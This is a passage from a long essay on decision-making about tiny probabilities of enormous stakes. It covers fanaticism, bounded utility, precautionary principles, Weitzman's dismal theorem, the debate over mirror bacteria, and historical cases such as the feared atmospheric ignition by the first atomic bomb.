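Wilkinson defends the reckless response with an example about charity. A donor can spend 2,000 dollars on bednets and be certain of preventing one death from malaria. Or she can fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might one day make infinitely many blissful lives possible. Even if the chance that her donation makes the difference is as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, a fanatic would judge the research better. Wilkinson admits that his own intuitive answer is "Surely not".

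He thinks that intuition deserves little trust, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Many people rate an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk at all. These findings show that people neglect some chances they ought to count, but not that they are wrong to neglect a chance of 2 in 10²². Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better explanation, which is that people who hear of enormous stakes and minute odds in real life naturally wonder whether someone is tricking them or whether their evidence is any good. They may carry that suspicion over to an example in which they are meant to set it aside.

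Monton argued that people live only once and can't expect a long shot to pay off within a lifetime. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. That would take a very large number of people. Even if all 8 billion people alive took a gamble every second with the same odds as the devil's last ticket, they would wait about 21,000 years on average for a win.

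Recklessness has worse problems than being counterintuitive. The St Petersburg player valued her game above any prize it could pay, and Beckstead and Thomas show that this oddity doesn't depend on expected value. Any reckless person can design such a game. She starts with some prize and finds a second one so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain. Then she finds a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers all these chances together is better than every prize it can pay. So if she holds a ticket for one such game, she knows that whatever she wins, she will want to exchange it for a ticket to a new game, even though the two tickets are equally good beforehand.

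Infinite prizes make matters worse. If a reckless person prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast number of happy years to 100 years for certain, she must also prefer the same chance of living forever, which is better still. The same reasoning applies to any chance and any finite alternative, so it brings back Pascal's original Wager, with its infinite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who have reached the limits of technology, could build a finite utopia, and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to looking for infinite value instead, and would continue as long as they weren't completely certain of failure.

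Today, the reckless might not behave so strangely, because keeping civilisation going is probably also the best way to promote infinite value. But their reasons would still be odd. Their main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite happiness, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

### A ceiling on how much anything counts

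The most natural defence of timidity is bounded utility, the view that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose the woman gives x years of happy life a utility of

x / (x + 1,000)

This is one half for a thousand years and gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. Her first few trades are excellent, but then the gains shrink:

| Trades made | Years | Utility of the years | Chance | Expected utility |
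|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.990099 | 0.995010 | 0.985158 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.999001 | 0.994015 | 0.993022 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.999900 | 0.993021 | 0.992922 |

She stops after the sixth trade with a 99.4% chance of a million years. The devil can't tempt her with a better prize on the seventh ticket, because even endless life would have a utility of at most 1, so the ticket's expected utility would be at most 0.993021.

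The ceiling also gives Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger. At his odds of one in 10 quadrillion, no promise can have an expected utility above 10⁻¹⁶, while the happy day Pascal would give up is worth about 3 × 10⁻⁶ on this scale. De Blanc suggested bounding utility for a related reason, so that expected utilities would converge.

The standard axioms of decision theory also favour a ceiling. One of them, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. Without a ceiling, a St Petersburg game can have infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing it, however small, with one dollar otherwise, is then better than two dollars for certain, which violates continuity. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1965. The argument applies only if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many possible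 prizes. Someone who uses them only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, such as those Bostrom's mugger offers, can satisfy them with or without a ceiling.

The cost of a ceiling is that a person close to it hardly cares about vast further gains. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

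If ten billion years bring her close enough to the ceiling, she will choose A, giving up a vast number of happy years to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

A ceiling doesn't even rule out all long shots. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia are almost certain that life in the past was as good as theirs, but they can't exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy was real. If the past was good, the world is already close to the ceiling, so the first policy can add little value. The second policy may therefore have the higher expected utility, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

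To dismiss a warning about a tiny chance of catastrophe, the sceptic needs a floor, a limit on how bad an outcome can count as being. Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to accept than a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less because there have already been many. A floor can also make people gamble recklessly with lives. Suppose an official counts the loss of L lives as L / (L + 1 million), so that no loss can count for more than 1. The certain death of 1 billion people then counts as 0.999. A 99% chance that all 8 billion die, with a 1% chance that nobody does, counts as 0.990, so she would choose the gamble.

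She can avoid this choice by replacing the 1 million in her formula with 1 trillion. The death of 8 billion people then counts as nearly eight times as bad as the death of 1 billion, which seems about right. But she now counts everyone alive at almost full value, so the floor doesn't help her answer a warning that humanity may end this century. It helps only against claims that trillions of lives are at stake.

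### Ten million people in ancient Egypt

A ceiling also makes choices depend on things that nobody can affect. It would be strange if the choice between two policies today depended on how many people flourished in ancient Egypt. Philosophers had already used this objection against the view that what matters is people's average wellbeing, and Wilkinson uses it against everyone who rejects fanaticism.

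Suppose the utility of N million flourishing lives over the whole of history is N / (N + 1). One project would certainly add 1 million such lives. Another has a 50% chance of adding 3 million and otherwise adds none. For simplicity, assume the only other people who ever flourished were Egyptians.

| Flourishing Egyptians | Utility of the safe project | Expected utility of the risky project |
|---|---|---|
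| None | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 10 million | 0.917 | 0.919 |

If there were none, the safe project is better, but if there were 10 million, the risky one is slightly better. So an official needs archaeological evidence to choose correctly.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every timid view has an extreme form of this problem, whether or not it involves a ceiling. Suppose one option has a tiny chance of creating some lives, and another has a trillion times that chance of creating a trillion times as many. The second is obviously better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy, beyond anyone's influence, will contain as many lives as the first option might create, but only in exactly those cases where the second option would succeed. Across both places, the first option gives a slightly higher chance that there will be any lives at all, and the second gives a slightly lower chance of far more lives. In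 some such case, a timid person must deny that the second option is better, even though only the other galaxy's prospects have changed.

Wilkinson also objects that multiplying all the prizes by the same factor shouldn't change which of two gambles is better. With the utility function from the Egyptian example and nobody else in history, a 90% chance of 2 million lives has an expected utility of 0.6, which beats 0.5 for 1 million lives for certain. If both prizes are 100 times larger, the certain option wins, with 0.99 against 0.90. A defender of ceilings can accept this more easily than the dependence on Egypt, since she believes that extra lives have declining value.

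### Fanatics have the same trouble

The argument Wilkinson considers his strongest is about ignorance. Archaeologists know less about the ancient Indus Valley than about Egypt. He argues that if fanaticism is false, a person who is uncertain how much good there was in the Indus Valley can face a choice in which a risky option is better than a safe one, even though the risky option would not be better once she learned the amount, whatever it was. She knows what she would conclude after years of research, yet she must conclude something different now. Wilkinson finds this much more absurd than fanaticism.

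Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, agrees that it would be strange, but shows that fanatics have to do it too. Take two separate St Petersburg games, one with slightly better prizes. Before anyone plays, the game with better prizes is clearly preferable. Once that game has paid out, the player has a finite prize, and a fanatic would rather have the other game than any finite prize. So she prefers the better game now, but knows that she will prefer the other one after learning the better game's result, whatever it is. Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism assumes that a person should never be in this position. Combined with his other assumptions, that implies that fanaticism is false, so his premises contradict each other.

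The argument about distant galaxies relies on the principle that events elsewhere, beyond anyone's influence, can't affect which option is better here. Russell uses an earlier proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which Goodsell had applied to populations, to show that this principle can't be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates happy lives instead of paying dollars. Let X and Y be games with the same probabilities in which every prize is one life smaller, so the possible prizes are 1 life, 3 lives, 7 lives and so on. W is clearly better than either X or Y. If events elsewhere are irrelevant, playing W here and repeating its result in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

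But the coin tosses can be arranged so that the totals are always equal. If an extra coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus 1. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. X and Y each still have the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W. The principle therefore implies that one total is better than another, even though the two are certain to be equal.

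Both of Russell's contradictions need games with infinitely many possible outcomes. If the principle about distant events covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, it is consistent and supports fanaticism. Russell wonders what could justify limiting the principle to those gambles, since the reason for believing it had nothing to do with the number of outcomes. Wilkinson (2023) replies to Russell and Goodsell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, maintaining that the premises of his Egyptian argument are defensible and that the argument remains compelling.

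Another of Russell's results matters more for warnings about catastrophe. He shows that someone can have a ceiling on utility and still ignore the Egyptians, by giving n happy lives a utility of −2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards zero as n grows. Adding k happy Egyptians would multiply every option's expected utility by 2⁻ᵏ, so the ranking would stay the same. But n is negative when an outcome contains more misery than happiness, and utility then has no floor. It is −1,024 at n = −10 and below −1 million at n = −20. Any chance of an awful outcome, however small, would therefore outweigh a certain smaller loss if the outcome were bad enough. Russell proves that, given a few other standard assumptions, anyone who wants the past to be irrelevant must be fanatical about gains, losses or both.

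Someone could avoid this by setting separate limits on the value of what happens here and the value of what happens far away, then adding the two values. Distant events would then never affect choices here, but moving a million happy people from a full galaxy to an empty one would improve the world even if their lives stayed the same. Russell says he doesn't know which view is right, and that every consistent one he has found is very strange.

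### Uncertainty about everything else

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) starts from the rule that one should never choose a stochastically dominated option, which is much weaker than maximising expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose someone can either save 1 life for certain or take an even chance of saving 3. Considered alone, neither option dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least 1 life and the second is more likely to save 3. But if what matters is the total value in the world, nobody knows how much there is apart from this choice. Suppose the total has to reach some level. Only the gamble reaches it if the gamble would succeed and the rest of the world is between 1 and 3 lives short. Only the certain option reaches it if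 the gamble would fail and the rest of the world is less than 1 life short. Success and failure are equally likely, and the first range is twice as wide. So if the chooser's uncertainty about the rest of the world is spread widely and smoothly enough, the gamble has the better chance of reaching every level, and the chooser must take it. But Pascal has only a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of success, and he gives up 1 happy day if he pays the mugger. Paying can dominate only if he thinks the rest of the world has less than about a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of falling within any range one day wide, so his uncertainty would have to cover at least 10¹⁶ happy days. If it doesn't, the rule allows him to keep his wallet whatever the mugger promises.

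That protection is weaker than it sounds. At 20,000 days to a life, 10¹⁶ days is only 500 billion lives, and someone's uncertainty about how many people live elsewhere in the universe may well be greater than that. Tarsney's rule might then require her to pay a mugger who promised enough. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" for a different reason. Where neither option dominates, the rule treats paying as no worse than refusing, so a sceptic who follows it can't say that someone who pays has made a mistake. Tarsney would accept this, since he set out to show only that such gambles are optional.

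### Setting the theory aside

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Beckstead and Thomas overlooked a fourth response. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he proposes treating decision theory as a tool that people may stop using when the values become huge. People chose rationally for hundreds of thousands of years without it. Physicists successfully use quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and they don't apply both to every problem. Many decision theorists already admit that their methods fail for the St Petersburg game. Schwitzgebel would ignore expected values when the probability falls below some vague level. He declines to say where that level is because he thinks nobody can give a precise rule for when the theory stops working.

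Richard Yetter-Chappell objected in the comments that dropping the formulas doesn't avoid the problem. If the woman would respond in some way to every offer the devil might make, her responses as a whole will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, even if she has never heard of decision theory. If Schwitzgebel means that there is no right way to respond, he has given up on the question of what she should do, and "formal" theories aren't to blame.

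Schwitzgebel answered that he would take the ticket for 10 years and refuse the one for 10⁵⁰⁰ years, and that he needn't decide in advance about the tickets in between. He said meeting the devil would upset so many of his beliefs that he can't predict what would then be reasonable. He also isn't sure that someone who lived for 10⁵⁰⁰ years would still be him.

This is a good answer for a person who will never meet the devil, but it is less useful to a government agency that has to publish its rules before it knows which dangers people will report. Because Schwitzgebel doesn't say how large a value must be to count as huge, two officials could both accept his view and still disagree about whether to calculate the expected loss from the death of 8 billion people.

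### When the claimant has no evidence

Someone who warns of a catastrophe without evidence might try to use the trilemma against a sceptic. He can argue that if she won't act on a tiny chance of catastrophe, she must be timid or non-transitive, and that both are absurd.

He can even repeat the demand for "some probability" at the level of theories. The sceptic rejects recklessness, but she can hardly be certain that it is false. Suppose she gives it one chance in a million and deals with her uncertainty between theories by maximising expected utility, as some philosophers recommend. If she also prefers any option that one of these theories favours and none opposes, her overall utility function has to be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

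u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where every weight is above zero. If one of the functions has no ceiling, the sum has none either. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that she must then be reckless herself, however little she believes in recklessness. But they add that this may be a reason to reject the method. She could follow the theory that she finds most probable instead, as Gustafsson and Torpman propose, and then a small credence in recklessness would have no effect on her choices.

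Even a sceptic who accepts recklessness doesn't yet owe the claimant anything, because recklessness is only a rule for weighing a given chance, and she must still judge what the chance is in his case. The woman in the story of the ladder knows the odds of every ticket. If a stranger in an alley offered her a ticket for ten more years of life, she would doubt that it worked at all, and the 0.999 printed on it would be no reason to think it did.

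A claimant who relies on recklessness may also lose out to a rival. If a sceptic pays the claimant because 3^^^^3 lives outweigh her doubts, she should abandon him for anyone who mentions an infinite reward, unless she is certain that the reward is impossible or thinks that paying the claimant is just as likely to secure it.

In many real disputes, the choice between these theories makes no difference. In the earlier example, a precaution has a burden equivalent to 1,000 lives, and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. A reckless official would approve the precaution only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8 million. An official with a floor set at a trillion lives would require almost exactly the same reduction, so neither could approve the precaution without evidence about the probability. They would disagree only if the claimant said that the catastrophe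 would also prevent quadrillions of future lives. The reckless official would then accept a much smaller reduction, while the other would count the quadrillions as roughly a trillion.

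## When does a mere possibility call for precaution?

Both officials need some idea of the probability before they can decide, but there may be no trustworthy estimate for a technology that nobody has built yet. A range from one in a trillion to one in ten would not help much either. Diplomats and environmental lawyers have faced this problem for decades, and their usual answer is the precautionary principle.

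### Two principles with one name

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form holds that people should not go ahead with an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this by telling people not to proceed with activities whose possible harm they do not fully understand.

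The weak form is easy to defend. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that scientists demand strong proof before they add a claim to textbook knowledge, because otherwise they would waste years on false leads. An official who waited for equally strong proof would have to ignore every early sign that a chemical was poisoning people. Hansson imagines searching for mislaid ammunition and finding a revolver empty. He might then say he knows that it is unloaded. But if someone pointed it at his head and asked whether they could pull the trigger, he could reasonably say no, because a mistake could now kill him, even though the evidence is the same.

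The weak form removes one bad excuse for inaction, but it doesn't tell an official which threats are serious or which measures are worth their cost. Someone who wants to ban an activity just because nobody can rule out a catastrophe needs the strong form.

### When the precaution might be the catastrophe

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified three components in every precautionary principle: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about that damage, and a remedy. One principle might require good evidence of serious pollution before officials regulate a factory, while another might require only a suspicion but recommend no more than further research. Manson was most critical of what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of an environmental catastrophe is enough to require the remedy.

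He objects that this principle defeats itself. Suppose a government bans all coal, oil and gas overnight because climate change might end civilisation. The ban might also wreck the economy, bring a dictator to power and lead to a nuclear war. That is far-fetched but possible, and the catastrophe principle requires only possibility, so it forbids the ban as well as the fuels. Possible catastrophes count against every option, much as other possible gods compete with the one in Pascal's wager.

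A supporter of the ban will probably answer that the war is much less likely than the climate disaster. She may well be right, but she is then comparing likelihoods, and the catastrophe principle was attractive only because it made that unnecessary.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that the strong form in general leads to paralysis. A new drug may injure patients if a regulator approves it, but other patients may die for lack of it if she waits until its safety is beyond doubt. Refusing to build nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal. Even a public health measure can injure people, as the American vaccination campaign of 1976 seems to have done. The strong form forbids all of these options, including doing nothing. Sunstein thinks the strong form appears to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

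A precautionary principle is also hard to state precisely while still allowing sensible compromises. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves impossibility results for two plausible versions, showing that they are difficult to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. If avoiding catastrophe always takes priority, no number of cured patients could justify raising its chance by one in a trillion. If some number could, the principle needs an exchange rate between cures and chances of catastrophe, which its supporters had hoped to do without.

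These objections are decisive against a rule that treats every possible catastrophe alike, but they have much less force if the rule requires us to check first whether there is any reason to take a particular possibility seriously.

### Preparing for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a rule in 2006. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, it is absurd, since a person who used it would never cross a road to meet a friend. Gardiner borrowed three restrictions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth. People should prepare for the worst case only when

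- they have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Hansson's visitor to the arms factory meets all four conditions. He has no idea how often a newly finished pistol is loaded, he gains only a moment's fun by pulling the trigger, the worst outcome is his death, and pistols sometimes contain bullets. A patient offered an untested cancer drug probably doesn't meet the second condition, because she cares a lot about being cured.

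Gardiner can use the fourth condition to answer Manson. Someone who opposes a precaution because it might lead to nuclear war has to show that this outcome, too, is realistic. But if "realistic" means "probable enough", the rule requires probabilities, even though it is meant for cases where people have none. Gardiner can fairly reply that people can often make a rough judgement when they can't give a number. For example, a chemist can tell whether a new chemical resembles ones that cause cancer, even though nobody knows the probability that it does.

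*There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's claim to have captured what people think about the central cases. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit those judgements better, and that no single formula covers them. That may be true of precaution in general, but Gardiner's conditions are still a useful checklist. The second is particularly easy to forget, and most real disputes don't meet it because the activity somebody wants to stop usually does some good.

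### Sorting one possibility from another

In his essay on nanotechnology, Hansson proposes two tests for telling a serious possibility from an idle one. One is the test of alternative effects, in which a person looks for an opposite result of the same action that is at least as plausible and as important. His example is the fear that armies will attack one another with flying robots the size of insects. The same robots could gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. A critic can reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and a supporter can reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson leaves that dispute open, but by this stage both sides are giving reasons.

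The test of alternative causes is to check whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with nanotechnology and people without it. Hansson replies that the world already has such divides in sanitation and medicine, and that any useful new technology would probably create another. The fear may be justified, but it is no more a reason to stop nanotechnology than to stop whatever technology would get the money instead.

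He later made the tests part of a longer procedure, in which people first collect possibilities that point in different directions and have scientists refute them or make them more specific where they can. Then they apply the two tests. For the possibilities that remain, they ask whether the danger is new, whether it is limited in space and time, and whether it would disturb a complex system that is now in balance. Finally, they imagine looking back on the decision after each possible outcome, and look for a choice they could still defend.

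The three questions about seriousness matter for practical reasons. If a danger is not new, people may already have evidence about it. The particle collider, for example, seemed less alarming once physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If a danger has no limits, nobody can contain a mistake and learn from it. If it disturbs something like an ecosystem, the effects are hard to predict.

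But none of the three questions is about how likely the danger is. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), recalls the scare of 1969 over polywater, a supposed form of water that would convert ordinary water into more of itself until no life was left on Earth. Polywater would have been new, unlimited and ruinous to every ecosystem, so all three answers would have made the danger look extremely serious. But its supposed properties made no sense to chemists, who soon showed that it didn't exist. Hansson's procedure therefore relies mostly on the scientists, and someone who skipped to the questions about seriousness would have gone on worrying about polywater.

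Scientists can also do useful work without proving something impossible. They cannot be completely certain that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella has never contributed to autism in any child. But they have compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children and found no difference in autism rates, and nobody has found a plausible way for the vaccine to contribute to autism. The link remains a bare possibility, and Hansson points out that it is equally possible in that sense that strawberry ice cream causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against it.

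He also warns that precautions are hard to withdraw. In the early 1980s, many countries imposed a lifelong ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Blood tests have since improved enough that a shorter waiting period gives the same protection, but many countries still had the lifelong ban when Hansson wrote. The ban reduced the supply of blood and may have encouraged prejudice.

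### When the expected loss has no limit

Gardiner's rule is for people who have no probabilities. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found that calculations using probabilities can also break down. His result, known as the dismal theorem, combines an idea about evidence with one about how much people mind being poor.

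The idea about evidence is that people who have to estimate how variable something is should give extreme values a higher probability than people who know. Suppose scientists are sure that some quantity follows a bell curve and know its average. If they also knew its standard deviation (its spread), they would put the chance of a value ten standard deviations above the average at about 1 in 10²³. If they instead had to estimate the spread from nine observations, the true curve might be wider than it looks. Averaging over the widths that the observations leave open, using a standard prior, turns the thin-tailed curve into one with fat tails and raises the chance to about 1 in 560,000.

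That alone does not make the expected loss infinite. The second idea is that there is no limit to how bad it is to get poorer. In a simple version, the badness of any level of consumption is one divided by that level, with today's level counted as 1, so halving consumption doubles the badness. If each standard deviation of bad luck halves consumption, a shock of 20 standard deviations is about 1,000 times worse than a shock of 10, but shocks of at least 20 are only about 400 times less likely than shocks of at least 10. A shock of 40 is about a million times worse than a shock of 20, but shocks of at least 40 are less than 500 times less likely than shocks of at least 20. The badness grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected badness is infinite, just as the expected prize is in the St Petersburg game.

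If this described climate change correctly, society should apparently give up almost anything to soften the worst outcomes. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. In a later paper, Nordhaus traced the infinite loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. If either is missing, the expected loss can be finite.

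The simple version shows how much depends on the second of these. Suppose consumption has a floor below which it can't fall:

| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Expected badness from shocks of more than 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | about 0.002 |
| One millionth | about 0.02 |
| One trillionth | about 16 |

The extreme shocks hardly matter with the highest floor but outweigh everything else with the lowest. Yet nobody could live on a thousandth of an average income, so everyone would die in every row. In practice, the worst case is that everybody dies, and an economist who wants to include it has to decide how bad that would be and how likely it is, two questions that the infinite loss seemed to make unnecessary.

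An infinite expected loss would also be useless for choosing a policy, a defect it shares with Pascal's Wager. If emissions cuts made the worst outcomes rarer but left the tail fat, the expected loss would be infinite with or without the cuts.

Economists can partly test whether real climate models behave as Weitzman feared. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimated how fat the tails were in three widely used models of the damage done by carbon emissions. Two did not support the theorem. The third did under most estimation methods, provided that it discounted future harm only a little. A separate analysis of previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its details. The basic idea holds up quite well against Nordhaus's reply. An economist who assumes thin tails for convenience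 can remove a catastrophe from her calculation without any evidence that it is unlikely.

### Mirror bacteria

A recent warning about synthetic biology is a good test of these rules, because we have no record from which to calculate a probability. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

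Nobody has created mirror life, but chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades. As The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains, some are promising as drugs. Enzymes have trouble breaking them down and the immune system tends not to react to them, so they could last longer in the body.

The same properties would be alarming in something that could reproduce. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. They argued that a sufficiently robust mirror bacterium could escape the defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it. Several of the scientists had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the danger. The group thought the first mirror organism was at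 least a decade away and would require major advances and a lot of money.

According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, a Ukrainian report on the warning about mirror bacteria, the scientists concluded that nobody should create such organisms, even ones with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. The scientists asked funders not to support work towards mirror life, but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

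The step from mirror molecules to a plague is conjecture. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, because many nutrients would be the wrong way round for it. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, says British government advisers have raised another doubt. The reversed structure might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. No experiment has settled which effect would matter more, because no mirror bacterium exists. For a catastrophe to happen, someone would have to build one, and it would have to escape, feed, spread and overcome its hosts. Nobody has reliable odds for that sequence.

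The threat from mirror bacteria still does much better on Hansson's tests than the one from polywater did. The mechanism follows from ordinary biochemistry, and people who wanted to build the organism took the danger seriously. The danger also depends on the reversed structure, so not every new bacterium would pose it. Mirror bacteria are new in a way that the collider was not, because biologists know of no natural ones whose harmlessness could reassure them. If mirror bacteria spread, nobody could reverse the spread, and they would disturb both immune systems and ecosystems.

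The strongest possibility on the other side is that a hostile government or a reckless laboratory makes a mirror bacterium anyway, and the countries that held back have no defence. That is a reason to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which scientists can do without making a living cell, but a much weaker reason to make the organism first. Gardiner's second condition also holds fairly well, since most of the benefits anyone has described come from mirror molecules rather than the organism.

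Some opponents of mirror bacteria argue less carefully. In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall applied a framework they had devised for experiments on dangerous germs. They asked whether the work would protect humanity from a significant threat, whether suitable experts had weighed its benefits and risks, and whether anyone could minimise the risks. They concluded that mirror organisms failed this test. They added that if a laboratory escape would be an existential risk, people must take "even the remotest possibility" of it seriously.

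Taken by itself, that last sentence is Manson's catastrophe principle and is open to the same reply as Mazzocchi's argument for banning recombinant DNA research. In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) agrees with their conclusion but accuses them of applying the framework selectively. They have supported gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and he argues that it fails the same questions. His complaint is reasonable whatever one thinks of that research, because people who say that remote possibilities matter have to consider them for work they like as well.

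Several bodies have acted despite the uncertainty. On 28 July 2026 the United States government published a policy banning several categories of high-risk biological research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reports that a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could have catastrophic effects in some scenarios, according to kz24.news, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem.

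Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a strategy published by the research organisation RAND. RAND treats the experts' assessment as sufficient reason to start planning now, and planning is a modest remedy that needs less evidence than a ban. It argues against waiting for a first organism, because containment may be impossible by then. It also wants the United States to work with China and other scientific powers, since a ban in one country makes little difference if a laboratory elsewhere carries on.

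The harder decisions concern the steps towards a mirror cell. РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*, another Ukrainian report, singles out the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. It would be a direct step towards a mirror organism, but it could also be a very good way to produce mirror proteins for medicine, so banning it could deny patients treatments they might want. Gardiner's second condition is then much less clearly met, and people who want to stop the work need better evidence of how much closer it would bring a living mirror cell.

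## What happened when officials acted on small chances?

Nobody knows yet whether banning work on mirror bacteria will prove wise. We do know the results of several older decisions about small chances, so we can compare what officials believed, what they could check, what they did and what expense or harm resulted.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. According to *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Edward Teller raised the fear that the explosion would start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. Heat from the bomb would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air, the fusion would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world.

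Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other physicists checked this by calculating how fast the air would gain and lose energy. Such a fire spreads only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it, and very hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the cooler air around it. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse about as often as their size allowed, although nobody had measured the actual rate.

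Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any under consideration could produce such temperatures.

Konopinski had settled the question during the war, according to Teller's account in Time's *The Work of Many Men*. The physicists tested the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the air did not burn. The checking took some theorists' time but did not stop the project.

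In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to the magazine Nautilus's account of the interview, Compton would go ahead only if the chance of igniting the air and sea was below three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports from the same interview that Compton had calculated the chance as slightly less than one in three million. The first figure is nine times the second. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first figure means an expected loss of about 6,900 lives, and the second about 770. When another writer revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was impossible.

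It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated either figure. Comparing energy gains with losses shows whether a fire would spread, but doesn't give a probability. That would have to come from the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which they don't seem to have estimated. The 1946 report, written a year after the test, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

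Bethe's wording also varied. He told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". He called ignition impossible only later.

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, presents the inquiry as a model of how to treat an extreme claim. The physicists neither dismissed the danger nor stopped work because it was possible. That description is fair, although the written record is less tidy than the commentary suggests.

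### Swine flu in 1976

Health officials could not make a comparable calculation when a new influenza virus appeared at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, early in 1976. One recruit died, 13 fell ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus. It resembled a pig strain that experts linked to the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. But by March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else, and no laboratory test could show how deadly it would be.

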